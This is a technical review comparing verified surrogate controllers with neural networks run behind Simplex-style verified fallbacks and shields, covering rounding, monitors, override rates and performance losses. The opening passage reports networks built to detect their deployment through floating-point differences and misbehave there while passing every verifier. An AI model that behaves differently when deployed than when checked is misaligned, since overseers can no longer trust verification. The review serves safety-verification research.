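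In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave properly in their mathematical version but badly in a chosen deployment. The networks detect where they are running by using differences in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. Every verifier they tested missed the bad behaviour. These networks were designed to do this, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but they prove that a correct result about the mathematical network doesn't guarantee anything about the deployed one.

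One response is to verify the network's code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on networks written in C, and describes the results of earlier attempts as mixed. Cordeiro and colleagues say the size of network code is a problem for these tools.

A simple decision tree avoids most of this because it only compares stored numbers with constants, so there are no sums that could change with the order of operations. The pendulum surrogate needs two multiplications and one addition, few enough to bound the error by hand. This simpler arithmetic is an advantage of deploying the surrogate, separate from having a proof about the closed loop.

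### Code generation, compilation and sensor processing

The tree still has to become a program, and the conversion can introduce errors. *FLInt* (2022) describes a generator that writes a tree as nested if-else statements in C. To save time, the code compares the stored bits of two floating-point numbers as though they were integers. This works for positive thresholds, but the order is reversed for negative ones, so the generator changes the signs and reverses the comparison. It also has to replace a threshold of minus zero with plus zero. A mistake in the negative case would swap two branches of a tree that engineers had already proved safe.

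Tools can also compute different outputs from the same tree. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that the scikit-learn library rounds the input to single precision before comparing it with the threshold, while ONNX compares two numbers of the same type. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), which presents a verifier for groups of trees that vote or average, says that the verifier and the product must use the same precision and the same formula for combining the trees. Summing the outputs and then dividing by the number of trees can give a slightly different answer from dividing each output first.

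Next, a compiler translates the program into machine code, and a fault in that step could invalidate the earlier guarantees. A small surrogate makes such faults easier to find. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 comparisons, so engineers can run the compiled code on values just below and just above each threshold and check that it takes the right branch. A neural network has no comparably short list of tests. The aviation rules set their own requirements for evidence about compiled code.

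The largest gap in the software may be in a step before the surrogate runs. The proof takes the state as given, but a machine has to work out its state from sensors. The Atari tree reads the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, which other software extracts from the screen image. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, but their analysis doesn't cover the extraction. If a neural network does the extraction, the product still contains a neural network after the surrogate replaces the controller.

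Many systems rescale each sensor value before passing it to the controller, and even this simple step can cause trouble. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes a converter that replaces division by y with multiplication by 1/y. The two are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ in the last digit on a computer, which is enough to send a decision tree down another branch. Cordeiro and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the difference between the quantities engineers care about, such as a stopping distance in metres, and the rescaled numbers a network receives. A surrogate that takes the same inputs as the network has the same gap.

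### Which gaps remain when the network stays

Gaps in the environment model affect option B, the network with a verified fallback, as much as a surrogate running alone. In the version by Zhu and colleagues, the monitor uses the environment model to predict the state that the network's action will lead to, and overrides the action if that state is outside the invariant. If the machine is heavier than in the model or the sensor is wrong, the prediction is wrong, and the fallback's proof depends on the same equations. Errors in sensor processing also affect option B, since the monitor needs to know the state.

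The safety proof does not require the deployed network to match its mathematical version, because the monitor checks the action the network actually produced, including any rounding error. The design still has to handle output that arrives late or is an invalid number. Floating-point format has a special value for invalid results, and testing whether that value is greater than zero always gives false. A monitor that overrides the network only "if E is greater than zero" would therefore let an invalid action through.

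The monitor's own rounding does matter, because a single comparison decides which controller is in control. Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2026), in *HELIX*, show how much work it takes to prove such a comparison correct. To determine whether a robot can safely proceed, their monitor compares the robot's distance to an obstacle with a limit that depends on the robot's speed. They started with the formula in exact numbers and translated it in stages into LLVM IR, a low-level language that compilers turn into machine code. They proved every stage with the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq.

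The comparison includes a safety margin for rounding of about a trillionth of a metre, which is too small to hamper the robot. The resulting program is 368 lines long, and the proofs and definitions behind it take up about 80,000. Most of those lines can be reused for other programs, and about 3,400 are specific to this monitor. The final translation into machine code is left to other projects. Engineers can evidently account for rounding if they put in the work, and the same method would suit a surrogate made of short formulas.

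*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns a verified model of a physical system into a machine-code program that guards an unverified controller, with a proof for each stage. The program includes one kind of monitor that checks the controller's actions and another that checks whether the physical system is moving as the model predicts. Zaliva and colleagues note that VeriPhy uses fixed-precision integer arithmetic instead of floating point.

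The second kind would be just as useful beside a surrogate that runs alone, since it can reveal a worn brake or an unexpected load. But it detects the mismatch only once the machine is already outside the conditions of the proof. Safety then depends on whatever emergency response the engineers prepared.

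## How does keeping the network behind a verified fallback work?

Under option B, the network controls the machine in most steps, and a verified program takes over whenever the network's action could take the machine out of the safe set. Engineers first developed this design for any complicated software they wanted to use but couldn't verify.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the design, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance controller. The high-performance controller can use any technique. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides about Sha's paper, gives neural networks as an example. The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify, and a monitor selects which controller runs the system.

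Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but can't verify a faster, more complicated program. They can still use the fast program if they allow it only to rearrange the items, check in a single pass that its output is in order, and set a timer. If the output is wrong or late, bubble sort runs instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

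Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's monitor instead checks the state the command would lead to. It accepts any command, good or bad, as long as the simple controller could still keep the system stable from that state.

As with the pendulum, the states that pass this test are only part of the permitted region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It can no longer stop in time, so a monitor that waits until the car reaches the edge of the permitted region switches too late. Sha's method finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the permitted region and that the system never leaves under the simple controller. The ellipsoid is an inductive invariant, and the monitor uses its boundary to decide when to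 switch.

The fallback has to be simple, not just different from the main controller. Foo reproduces a model from Sha's paper in which a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works 90.5% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally to write their own versions, each version works only 74.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 83.3% of the time even if their faults are independent, which is still worse than the single program. A simple fallback avoids this problem because it needs little effort to become reliable.

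The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Sha describes a sophisticated main controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

### The shield, one step at a time

The shield that Zhu and colleagues built is a Simplex design in which the surrogate P is the trusted controller and P's invariant sets the boundary. At every step, the shield does the following:

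1. It reads the current state and the action that the network proposes.
2. It uses the environment model to predict the next state under that action.
3. It tests whether the predicted state is in the invariant. For the Duffing oscillator, this means computing E₁ and E₂ and checking whether either is zero or negative.
4. If the state is in the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. If not, the shield discards that action and uses P's action for the current state.

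The system considers the network's output again at the next step. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) defines a Simplex filter by essentially the same rule.

In the one-variable system x′ = x + u, for example, N outputs +0.2 at x = 0.9005, which is inside its faulty band. The shield predicts that this would take x to 1.1005, outside the invariant, so it uses P's action, −0.5x, instead, and x drops to about 0.45. Everywhere else, N's action passes the test. The shield makes N safe without anyone having to find the faulty band first.

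### Why the system stays safe whatever the network does

Whenever the system is in the invariant, its next state is too. The shield accepts the network's action only after checking that it keeps the system in the invariant. If the shield rejects the action, P acts instead, and the proof about P guarantees that one step from any state in the invariant leads to another state in it. Since the system starts in the invariant, it never leaves, and since the invariant contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

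The argument holds for any network, even one that is badly trained or outputs random numbers. The shield checks one action at a time, which removes the need for a proof about all the network's actions.

Keeping the network behind a verified fallback also makes it easier to update. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. Under option A, every new surrogate needs its own proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that the fallback mechanism is meant to increase confidence in safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller itself.

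### What the argument depends on

The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- the shield reads the current state correctly, and the environment model predicts the next one correctly;
- disturbances stay below a known limit, and the test allows for them;
- the system is in the invariant when the shield starts work;
- the shield finishes its check in time to override the action;
- the monitor's code is correct, and a fault in the network can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback.

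Option A also needs an accurate model, but a shield can be much more sensitive to errors. In the one-variable system, P alone tolerates an error of up to 0.5 per step. The basic shield, however, accepts a network action with a predicted result of exactly x = 1, and then the smallest error pushes the system out.

To tolerate an error of d, the shield must leave a margin of d by accepting an action only if the predicted x is between −(1 − d) and 1 − d. A larger margin makes the system more robust but allows the network fewer actions. With d = 0.5, the shielded system tolerates as much error as P alone, but the shield accepts only the network's actions for which the predicted x is between −0.5 and 0.5.

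Sensor faults have a similar effect. Suppose x is 0.8 but the sensor reads 0.4. P alone would output −0.2, and x would fall to 0.6, which is safe. A network that receives 0.4 might output +0.5. The shield also receives 0.4, so it predicts 0.9 and accepts the action, and x becomes 1.3. The monitor can't catch this error because it relies on the same sensor as the network. A separate sensor for the monitor would help, provided the two sensors don't fail in the same way.

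The starting condition matters if someone switches the shield on while the machine is already running, or if an unexpected knock moves the system out of the invariant. Outside the invariant, P may still be the best controller available, but there is no proof that it will succeed.

The fallback works only if the monitor triggers it early enough, and the monitor's check itself takes time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, work out how far ahead each check must cover. Suppose the monitor reads the state every ε seconds, each check takes less than ε, and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, such as the time a car needs to stop. Each check must then cover the next h + 2ε seconds, with one ε for the time before its result is ready and the other for the time until the next result replaces it. With readings every 0.1 seconds and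 a stopping time of 2 seconds, that is 2.2 seconds.

The last condition concerns the rest of the software. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex components can't corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it tolerates every fault they have planned for. A correct formula for P helps little if the network can crash the processor they share. The monitor must also handle rounding and invalid numbers correctly.

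### The same program with and without a network

Options A and B can use the same verified program. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their programs both as the only controller and as a shield around the network. The table shows how the two options differ.

| Part | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program P | chooses every action | acts only after an override |
| Invariant | selects the branch of P, if P has several | also tests every predicted state |
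| Environment model | needed for the proof | also runs in the product |
| Neural network | not in the product | proposes every action |

If the proof's assumptions hold, neither product reaches an unsafe state, so the proof gives no safety reason to prefer option B. If they fail, P alone may have more margin, because it can steer towards the middle of the safe set while a shielded network may operate near the edge. A well-trained network might handle conditions missing from the model better than P does, but only tests could show that.

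Option B is therefore justified mainly if the network and the monitor improve the machine's performance enough to outweigh the extra software, computing time and verification work. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the shielded network settled faster than the program alone on all 15 benchmarks.

### Unnecessary overrides and repeated switching

A shield often blocks actions that would have been harmless, because the invariant the solver can prove may be much smaller than the set of states from which P would stay safe. Zhu and colleagues examined the overrides on their hardest benchmark, an oscillator with 18 state variables, and found that 74% prevented an unsafe decision and 26% were unnecessary.

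A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger invariant but takes longer to evaluate at every step. For a self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced overrides by only 4% and increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%. For a line of eight cars, the solver found no suitable invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

If an invariant is hard to write down, the monitor can instead predict what the fallback would do from the current state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a wall, with hard braking as its fallback. The car is in a safe state if braking would stop it before the wall, and a fast enough computer can calculate this while the car is moving.

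Handing control back to the network can lead to repeated overrides. Suppose a network in the one-variable system always outputs +0.3. Starting from zero, x goes to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The next step would take it to 1.2, so the shield uses P's action and x drops to 0.45. The network then pushes x up to 0.75, the shield overrides it again, and this continues forever. The system stays safe but never settles at zero, which it would do under P alone. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder form of this with the eight cars. After an override, the network often chose another unsafe action at the very next step, and it took several overrides to reach states that the network could handle.

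Leaving the fallback in charge for longer can reduce this. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) uses two nested regions. The main controller works in the inner region. When the system leaves that region, a backup controller takes over, keeps the system within the outer region, and must complete the recovery by a deadline.

Another method changes the network's action as little as possible instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues call this an active set invariance filter. When N outputs +0.2 at x = 0.9, the filter could reduce the output to +0.1, which leads to exactly x = 1, whereas P would have chosen −0.45. The filter can always find an acceptable action, because P's action is acceptable. The machine moves more smoothly but stays closer to the edge of the safe set, so the margin for errors matters more.

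A shield can also keep a machine safe while preventing it from completing its task. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters for self-driving cars mainly check for dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. The framework also checks whether a command would still let the car pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

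### Cheaper and more permissive shields

In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) replace the polynomial test with a much simpler one. Their tool, Aegis, builds a linear fallback and compares its action with the network's. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the shield uses the fallback's action. For the pendulum, the fallback is about −1.91η + 0.99ω and the threshold is about 0.22. The shield doesn't need to predict the next state or evaluate a polynomial.

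Aegis starts with a standard linear controller and computes the set of starting states from which that controller stays safe. If some required starting states are missing from the set, Aegis adjusts the controller and tries again. When the set covers them all, the fallback is proved safe for a linear approximation of the environment. Aegis then runs simulations to choose the threshold, aiming to eliminate safety violations with as few unnecessary overrides as possible.

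Shi and colleagues compared these shields with the earlier kind on eight control systems, with 1,000 runs each. Without a shield, the networks violated the safety property in an average of 79 runs per 1,000, and both kinds of shield reduced this to zero. The table gives the other averages.

| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues' method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
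| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Time to build the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

However, only the fallback in Aegis is verified. Nobody has proved that every action within the threshold is safe, so the evidence for the combined system is that it passed 1,000 simulated runs. Safety depends heavily on the threshold. When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned thresholds with random ones, an average of 117 runs per 1,000 became unsafe, which is worse than having no shield.

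A threshold rule can be proved safe if engineers set the threshold no higher than the error P can tolerate. In the one-variable system, P stays safe when its action is off by up to 0.5, so a shield that overrides the network whenever its action differs from P's by more than 0.5 is safe at every step. This shield would override N's faulty action, which differs from P's by about 0.65, but it would also block some harmless actions. At x = 0, for example, an action of +0.6 leads to a safe state but differs from P's action by 0.6.

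Shi and colleagues also measured how many steps each controller needed to reach a steady state. The networks alone took 13.3 steps on average, the shielded networks 23.6, and the fallbacks alone 25.1. The shielded networks kept only about an eighth of the networks' advantage over the fallbacks. This is surprising, since the shields intervened only about once every three runs. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a general trade-off between safety and stability. If a product behaved the same way, an engineer would gain little by keeping the network.

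Adhikary and Dey focus on improving the fallback, looking for backup controllers that are safe over the largest possible region and recover quickly. To guarantee fast recovery, they require a function V, which measures how far the system is from its target, to shrink by at least a fixed fraction α at every step. With α = 0.1, V halves within seven steps. They also design several backup controllers that run at different rates, so that a busy processor can use a slower one. Switching between rates can temporarily destabilize a stable system, so they allow only switches that preserve the required recovery speed. Their method applies to systems that engineers can describe with linear equations near an operating point.

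*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback in advance. Designers can then use powerful fallbacks that are hard to verify, such as model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues do something similar for barrier certificates that are neural networks. Proving such a certificate for every state can take too long, so their monitor checks it only in the region that the system could reach soon. They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. For a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked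 20 seconds ahead.

The monitor also raised more alarms when it looked further ahead. For one faulty certificate, it raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. The longer forecasts include many states that the satellite might never enter, so some of these alarms may be unnecessary. Because the check happens in flight, the operators learn that the certificate is faulty only when they already need a safe response. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this response may come too late near the edge of the safe set.

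### Flight-tested examples

In the best-known success of this design, the main controller was a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need a model of the pilot, and a shield can likewise work without a model of the network.

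The French company Thales has flown a version with a neural network. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* describes a surveillance drone, the UAS100, that follows a moving car, so nobody can plan its route in advance. Once a second, a network trained by reinforcement learning receives the current positions and outputs a direction and how sharply to turn. Thales puts the reliability of such a system below 99%, but the chance of a catastrophic failure should be no more than one in 10 million.

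The drone therefore carries two computers. A fast one runs the network, and a slower one, built to a high assurance level, checks each proposed trajectory. The slower computer rejects any trajectory that the drone can't fly or that conflicts with obstacles listed in a database. It also stores contingency trajectories that end the flight safely if something fails. Thales tested the drone in Canada on following cars and on detecting and avoiding power lines.

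The fast computer also generates the contingency trajectories, and the high-assurance computer checks them. This makes the design closer to that of Mehmood and colleagues than to a fallback that engineers prove safe in advance. The design's safety depends on the checks and on the data they use. For example, if an obstacle is missing from the database, the high-assurance computer can approve a trajectory that runs into it.

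## How much performance is lost by discarding the network?

In published comparisons, some surrogates perform as well as the networks they replace, while the worst takes three and a half times as long to complete its task. In a few tests, the surrogate outperformed its network. The result depends on the task, the form of the surrogate and, to a surprising degree, what the researchers chose to measure.

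### Fifteen control problems

Zhu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running each verified program both alone and as a shield around the network. For each of 15 benchmarks, they simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps and recorded the average number of steps the system needed to reach a steady state. The program alone was always slower than the shielded network, but the difference varied widely. The table shows six of the systems.

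| System | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone | Ratio | Unsafe runs without shield | Overrides by shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 11.9 | 12.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 44.2 | 58.6 | 1.33 | 60 | 65 |
| Oscillator (18 variables) | 693.5 | 1,135.3 | 1.64 | 371 | 93,703 |
| Data-centre cooling | 14.6 | 40.1 | 2.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart-pole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 | 2.81 | 47 | 1,799 |
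| Self-driving car | 145.9 | 513.6 | 3.52 | 61 | 236 |

The median ratio across the 15 systems is 1.36, and only three have a ratio above 2. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so the motor loses 3 milliseconds and the cart-pole loses 12 seconds.

On seven of the 15 systems, including data-centre cooling, the network never failed in 1,000 runs and the shield never intervened. An engineer who used the program for data-centre cooling would accept slower cooling to rule out a failure that nobody had observed. At the other extreme, the oscillator's network failed in more than a third of the runs, and the shield had to override it in about 1.9% of all steps. The shield added 21% to the running time, compared with 2% to 10% on the other systems. Even so, the shielded network reached a steady state sooner than the program.

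These ratios may overstate what a manufacturer would lose. Zhu and colleagues built their programs to guard the network and didn't require them to match its performance. Engineers who planned to ship the program alone would probably tune it for speed as well.

Time to a steady state also doesn't measure how much energy the controller uses, how far the system overshoots, how roughly it moves or how much the machine wears. An average time doesn't show how long the slowest run took.

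### Tasks where the tree matches the network

Bastani and colleagues found no loss on three tasks. Like the networks, their decision trees won all 21 points in Atari Pong, survived all 250 steps of toy Pong, and balanced the pole for all 200 steps of cart-pole.

All three scores are the highest possible, so they can't show whether the network was better in some other way. Cart-pole, for example, has no loss in one set of results and a ratio of 2.81 in the other. The two versions of the task differ somewhat, and so do the measures. Bastani and colleagues' reward counts the steps during which the pole stays up, so a controller that wobbles throughout the run can still get the maximum score, while Zhu and colleagues' measure counts the wobbling as lost time.

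A perfect score can also require a much larger tree, which takes longer to verify. In Atari Pong, a tree of 31 nodes was enough to match the opponent, and 127 nodes gave a score of 20. Reaching the perfect score of 21 took 769 nodes, six times as many.

### Why walking robots are harder to copy

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks for ten standard tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table gives the average reward for seven of these tasks. Higher rewards are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

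| Task | What the controller sets | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | one of 2 pushes | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | one of 3 pushes | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar lander | one of 4 engine commands | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 2 engine throttles | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 2 joint torques | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 6 joint torques | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 6 joint torques | 3,917 | 1,815 |

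The trees lost little or nothing on the simple tasks but about half the reward on the two legged robots. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few, and a rough calculation supports this. In an ordinary tree, each leaf holds one fixed action. If 1,024 leaves cover two torques evenly, each torque can take 32 different values. With six torques, each can take only about three (3.2⁶ ≈ 1,024). A real tree does better than an even grid by putting more leaves where the robot spends its time, but it still replaces smooth movements with a limited set of fixed ones.

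A larger tree can reduce the loss. Bastani and colleagues copied a half-cheetah network into a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4%. Ringer and Tokic's smaller tree scored higher than both, though it lost 44% relative to its own network. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different versions of the simulator. Even so, a percentage loss depends as much on the quality of the network as on the quality of the copy, so a copy of a better network can lose a larger percentage and still score higher.

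The number of state variables matters too. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 surrogates, including small trees, linear formulas and very small networks. These nearly always matched the original networks on classic control problems such as cart-pole, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some compact surrogates reached the pass mark on Pong (20 state variables) and half-cheetah (17), but none did on the submarine game Seaquest (180). The pass marks aren't always demanding, though. The one for half-cheetah was 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's network earned.

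Controllers with more inputs also tend to need bigger trees. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone study, each controller had 50 inputs. A tree 15 levels deep contained about 1,800 comparisons, and one 20 levels deep contained about 4,200.

No form of surrogate was best on every task. Kohler and colleagues got the best balance of simplicity and reward from a tree on Pong but from a tiny neural network on lunar lander. Formulas can output any push, so they aren't limited to a fixed set of actions. They suit systems with linear dynamics, but their performance varies even there. On the five linear systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the program took between 1.03 and 1.70 times as long as the shielded network.

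Small imitation errors can accumulate in closed loop, whatever form the surrogate takes. Bastani and colleagues show that the upper bound on total loss can grow with the square of the run's length unless the surrogate is accurate in the critical states.

Adding leaves doesn't always help, either. Ringer and Tokic pruned their tree for the continuous lunar lander step by step. It earned 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126, and 78% with 32. Results varied a lot between runs, so part of this pattern may be noise. Still, an engineer looking for the smallest acceptable tree should test many sizes instead of stopping at the first drop.

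### Surrogates that outperform their network

On the ordinary lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted, learning accidental details of its training runs that the simpler tree left out.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The controller chooses from 219 actions to relieve overloaded lines by changing how the substations connect them. A decision tree with 199 nodes chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but it earned 23.3% more reward than the network and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network.

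The paper gives three possible reasons why the tree did better than the network. First, the network was only partly trained and still chose some of its actions at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. Second, the tree's training data included only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, so the tree used its nodes for decisions that mattered. Third, a tree can easily use yes-or-no facts about which equipment is connected where. The first reason suggests that the network would also improve with more training, or if it always took the action it rated highest.

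Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest, a group of 100 trees that vote. It agreed with the network in just 63.3% of states but performed almost exactly as well as the single tree, so fidelity is a poor guide to performance as well as to safety.

Although the tree did better on average, it briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its limit in one run that it completed. The simulator allows short overloads, but a grid operator might not. The tree also relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may work badly if the same connections occur with different loads. They recommend adding safety filters and a conservative fallback before deploying it.

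### Trees trained without copying a network

Some of the loss comes from imitating the network and not from the simplicity of the tree. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) separated the two effects by searching directly for the small tree with the highest expected reward. They wrote each problem as a set of linear equations and yes-or-no choices and used a solver for the search. Trees with at most seven comparisons came close to the best policy of any size in 8 of 13 small problems.

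In one problem, an agent crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes in it. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best policy scores 1, the best small tree the solver found scored 0.68. A tree of the same depth that VIPER copied from the best policy scored 0.19. The best policy often goes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of the tree's few leaves to copy the moves there. But the tree couldn't follow the whole route and never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

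Vos and Verwer's direct search method needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, and their largest problem, tic-tac-toe, had 2,424 states. The tree their solver had found for that game after two hours scored 0.43, while VIPER's scored 0.80.

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs only a simulator. It searches all trees up to a given size for the one that reaches the goal soonest from the chosen starting states. For a tree with n comparisons, p possible tests and k actions, the number of candidates is about pⁿ × kⁿ⁺¹. With 100 tests and two actions, that is 16 million for three comparisons and about 26 quadrillion for seven. The algorithm skips any tree that would produce a run it has already seen, but the search is still practical only for small trees. Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that small trees can't control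 every system.

A third method trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning. Ordinary network training adjusts numbers gradually, which doesn't work with hard yes-or-no comparisons, so researchers temporarily replace each comparison with a smooth transition. In a bachelor's thesis, *SPLIT-PO*, Hellouin de Menibus (2025) trained trees with a linear formula in each leaf. On the continuous lunar lander, the trees scored between 130 and 285, compared with 287 for a network. The best tree lost almost no performance, but the method was unreliable and needed more training data than the network.

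Zhu and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to train a linear formula directly to keep a pendulum upright with only weak pushes. Many attempts failed, but they quickly found a formula that worked when they used a trained network as a guide. A network can therefore be worth training even if the manufacturer never ships it.

### Gear shifts and heat pumps

For real equipment, the surrogate should often be compared with the controller already in use, which may be much worse than the network. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, studied automatic gear shifting with Bosch Engineering. The controller chooses a gear based on the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. The car industry's software standard does not cover machine learning, so they converted each network into a tree and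 the tree into a look-up table.

The controllers were tested on a simulated standard driving cycle. A speed fault occurs when the car strays too far from the required speed for more than a second, and a test allows at most ten faults.

| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with 3 levels | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

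The tree beat the existing controller on both measures, but it kept only about a quarter of the network's fuel advantage over that controller. This was a favourable example, since Laflamme and colleagues picked the smallest tree that outperformed the existing controller, and trees of this size varied a lot. Across 34 networks, the trees' fuel economy settled close to the networks' once the trees had about nine levels.

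The table form limits how far an engineer can go in that direction. The table has one entry for each combination of input ranges, and an input with n thresholds has n + 1 ranges. The small tree has one threshold for the pedal, two for the car's speed and four for the engine's speed, which gives 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 entries. A tree with six levels can have 63 comparisons. If they are all different and divided equally among the three inputs, the table has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 entries. Shipping the tree as nested if-statements would avoid this growth, but engineers would lose a format they know well.

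A person can check all 30 entries. Laflamme and colleagues noticed that one entry shifts down to fifth gear at high speed, where both the network and the existing controller stay in eighth. An engineer could correct that entry by hand and rerun the test, so some of the lost performance may be recoverable.

The fuel figures don't measure driver comfort or wear. The reward didn't include them either, so both the network and the tree changed gear far more often than the existing controller. If a manufacturer limited the number of gear changes, the network's advantage and the tree's loss might both be different.

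*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports a smaller loss for a heating system. The researchers trained trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 comparisons on two months of data and tested them on another 14 days. Larger trees earned rewards closer to the network's, and trees built branch by branch came close with fewer comparisons than trees of a fixed shape. Two weeks is a short test for a heating system, which has to work in every season.

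### Do programs generalise better than networks?

A loss on the training task might be acceptable if the surrogate coped better with new situations. In 2018, Verma and colleagues reported that their racing programs drove more smoothly and transferred more easily to unfamiliar tracks. Several later papers made similar claims about other tasks.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated some of these experiments and found that the comparisons had been unfair to the networks. They suspected that the racing programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. The original reward was essentially speed along the track minus penalties for drifting sideways and for being away from the centre. The researchers halved the weight on speed and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes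 and seconds and, for the new networks, the share that completed each unfamiliar track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
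| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The program was 13% slower than the original network on one training track and 45% slower on the other. The original networks crashed on all four new tracks, but most of the cautious networks finished, and on Ruudskogen they were half a minute faster than the program. This supports the idea that caution mattered more than the form of the controller. However, only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete the first training track and only 4 of 15 the second, and the results leave out the rest, which weakens this evidence.

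In the second experiment, which used a robot on a grid, earlier networks had learned to solve tasks on small grids but failed on grids of 100 by 100 squares. Some of these networks received the entire grid as input, while the programs used only the squares next to the robot. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view plus its own last action, it solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grids, compared with two for the programs.

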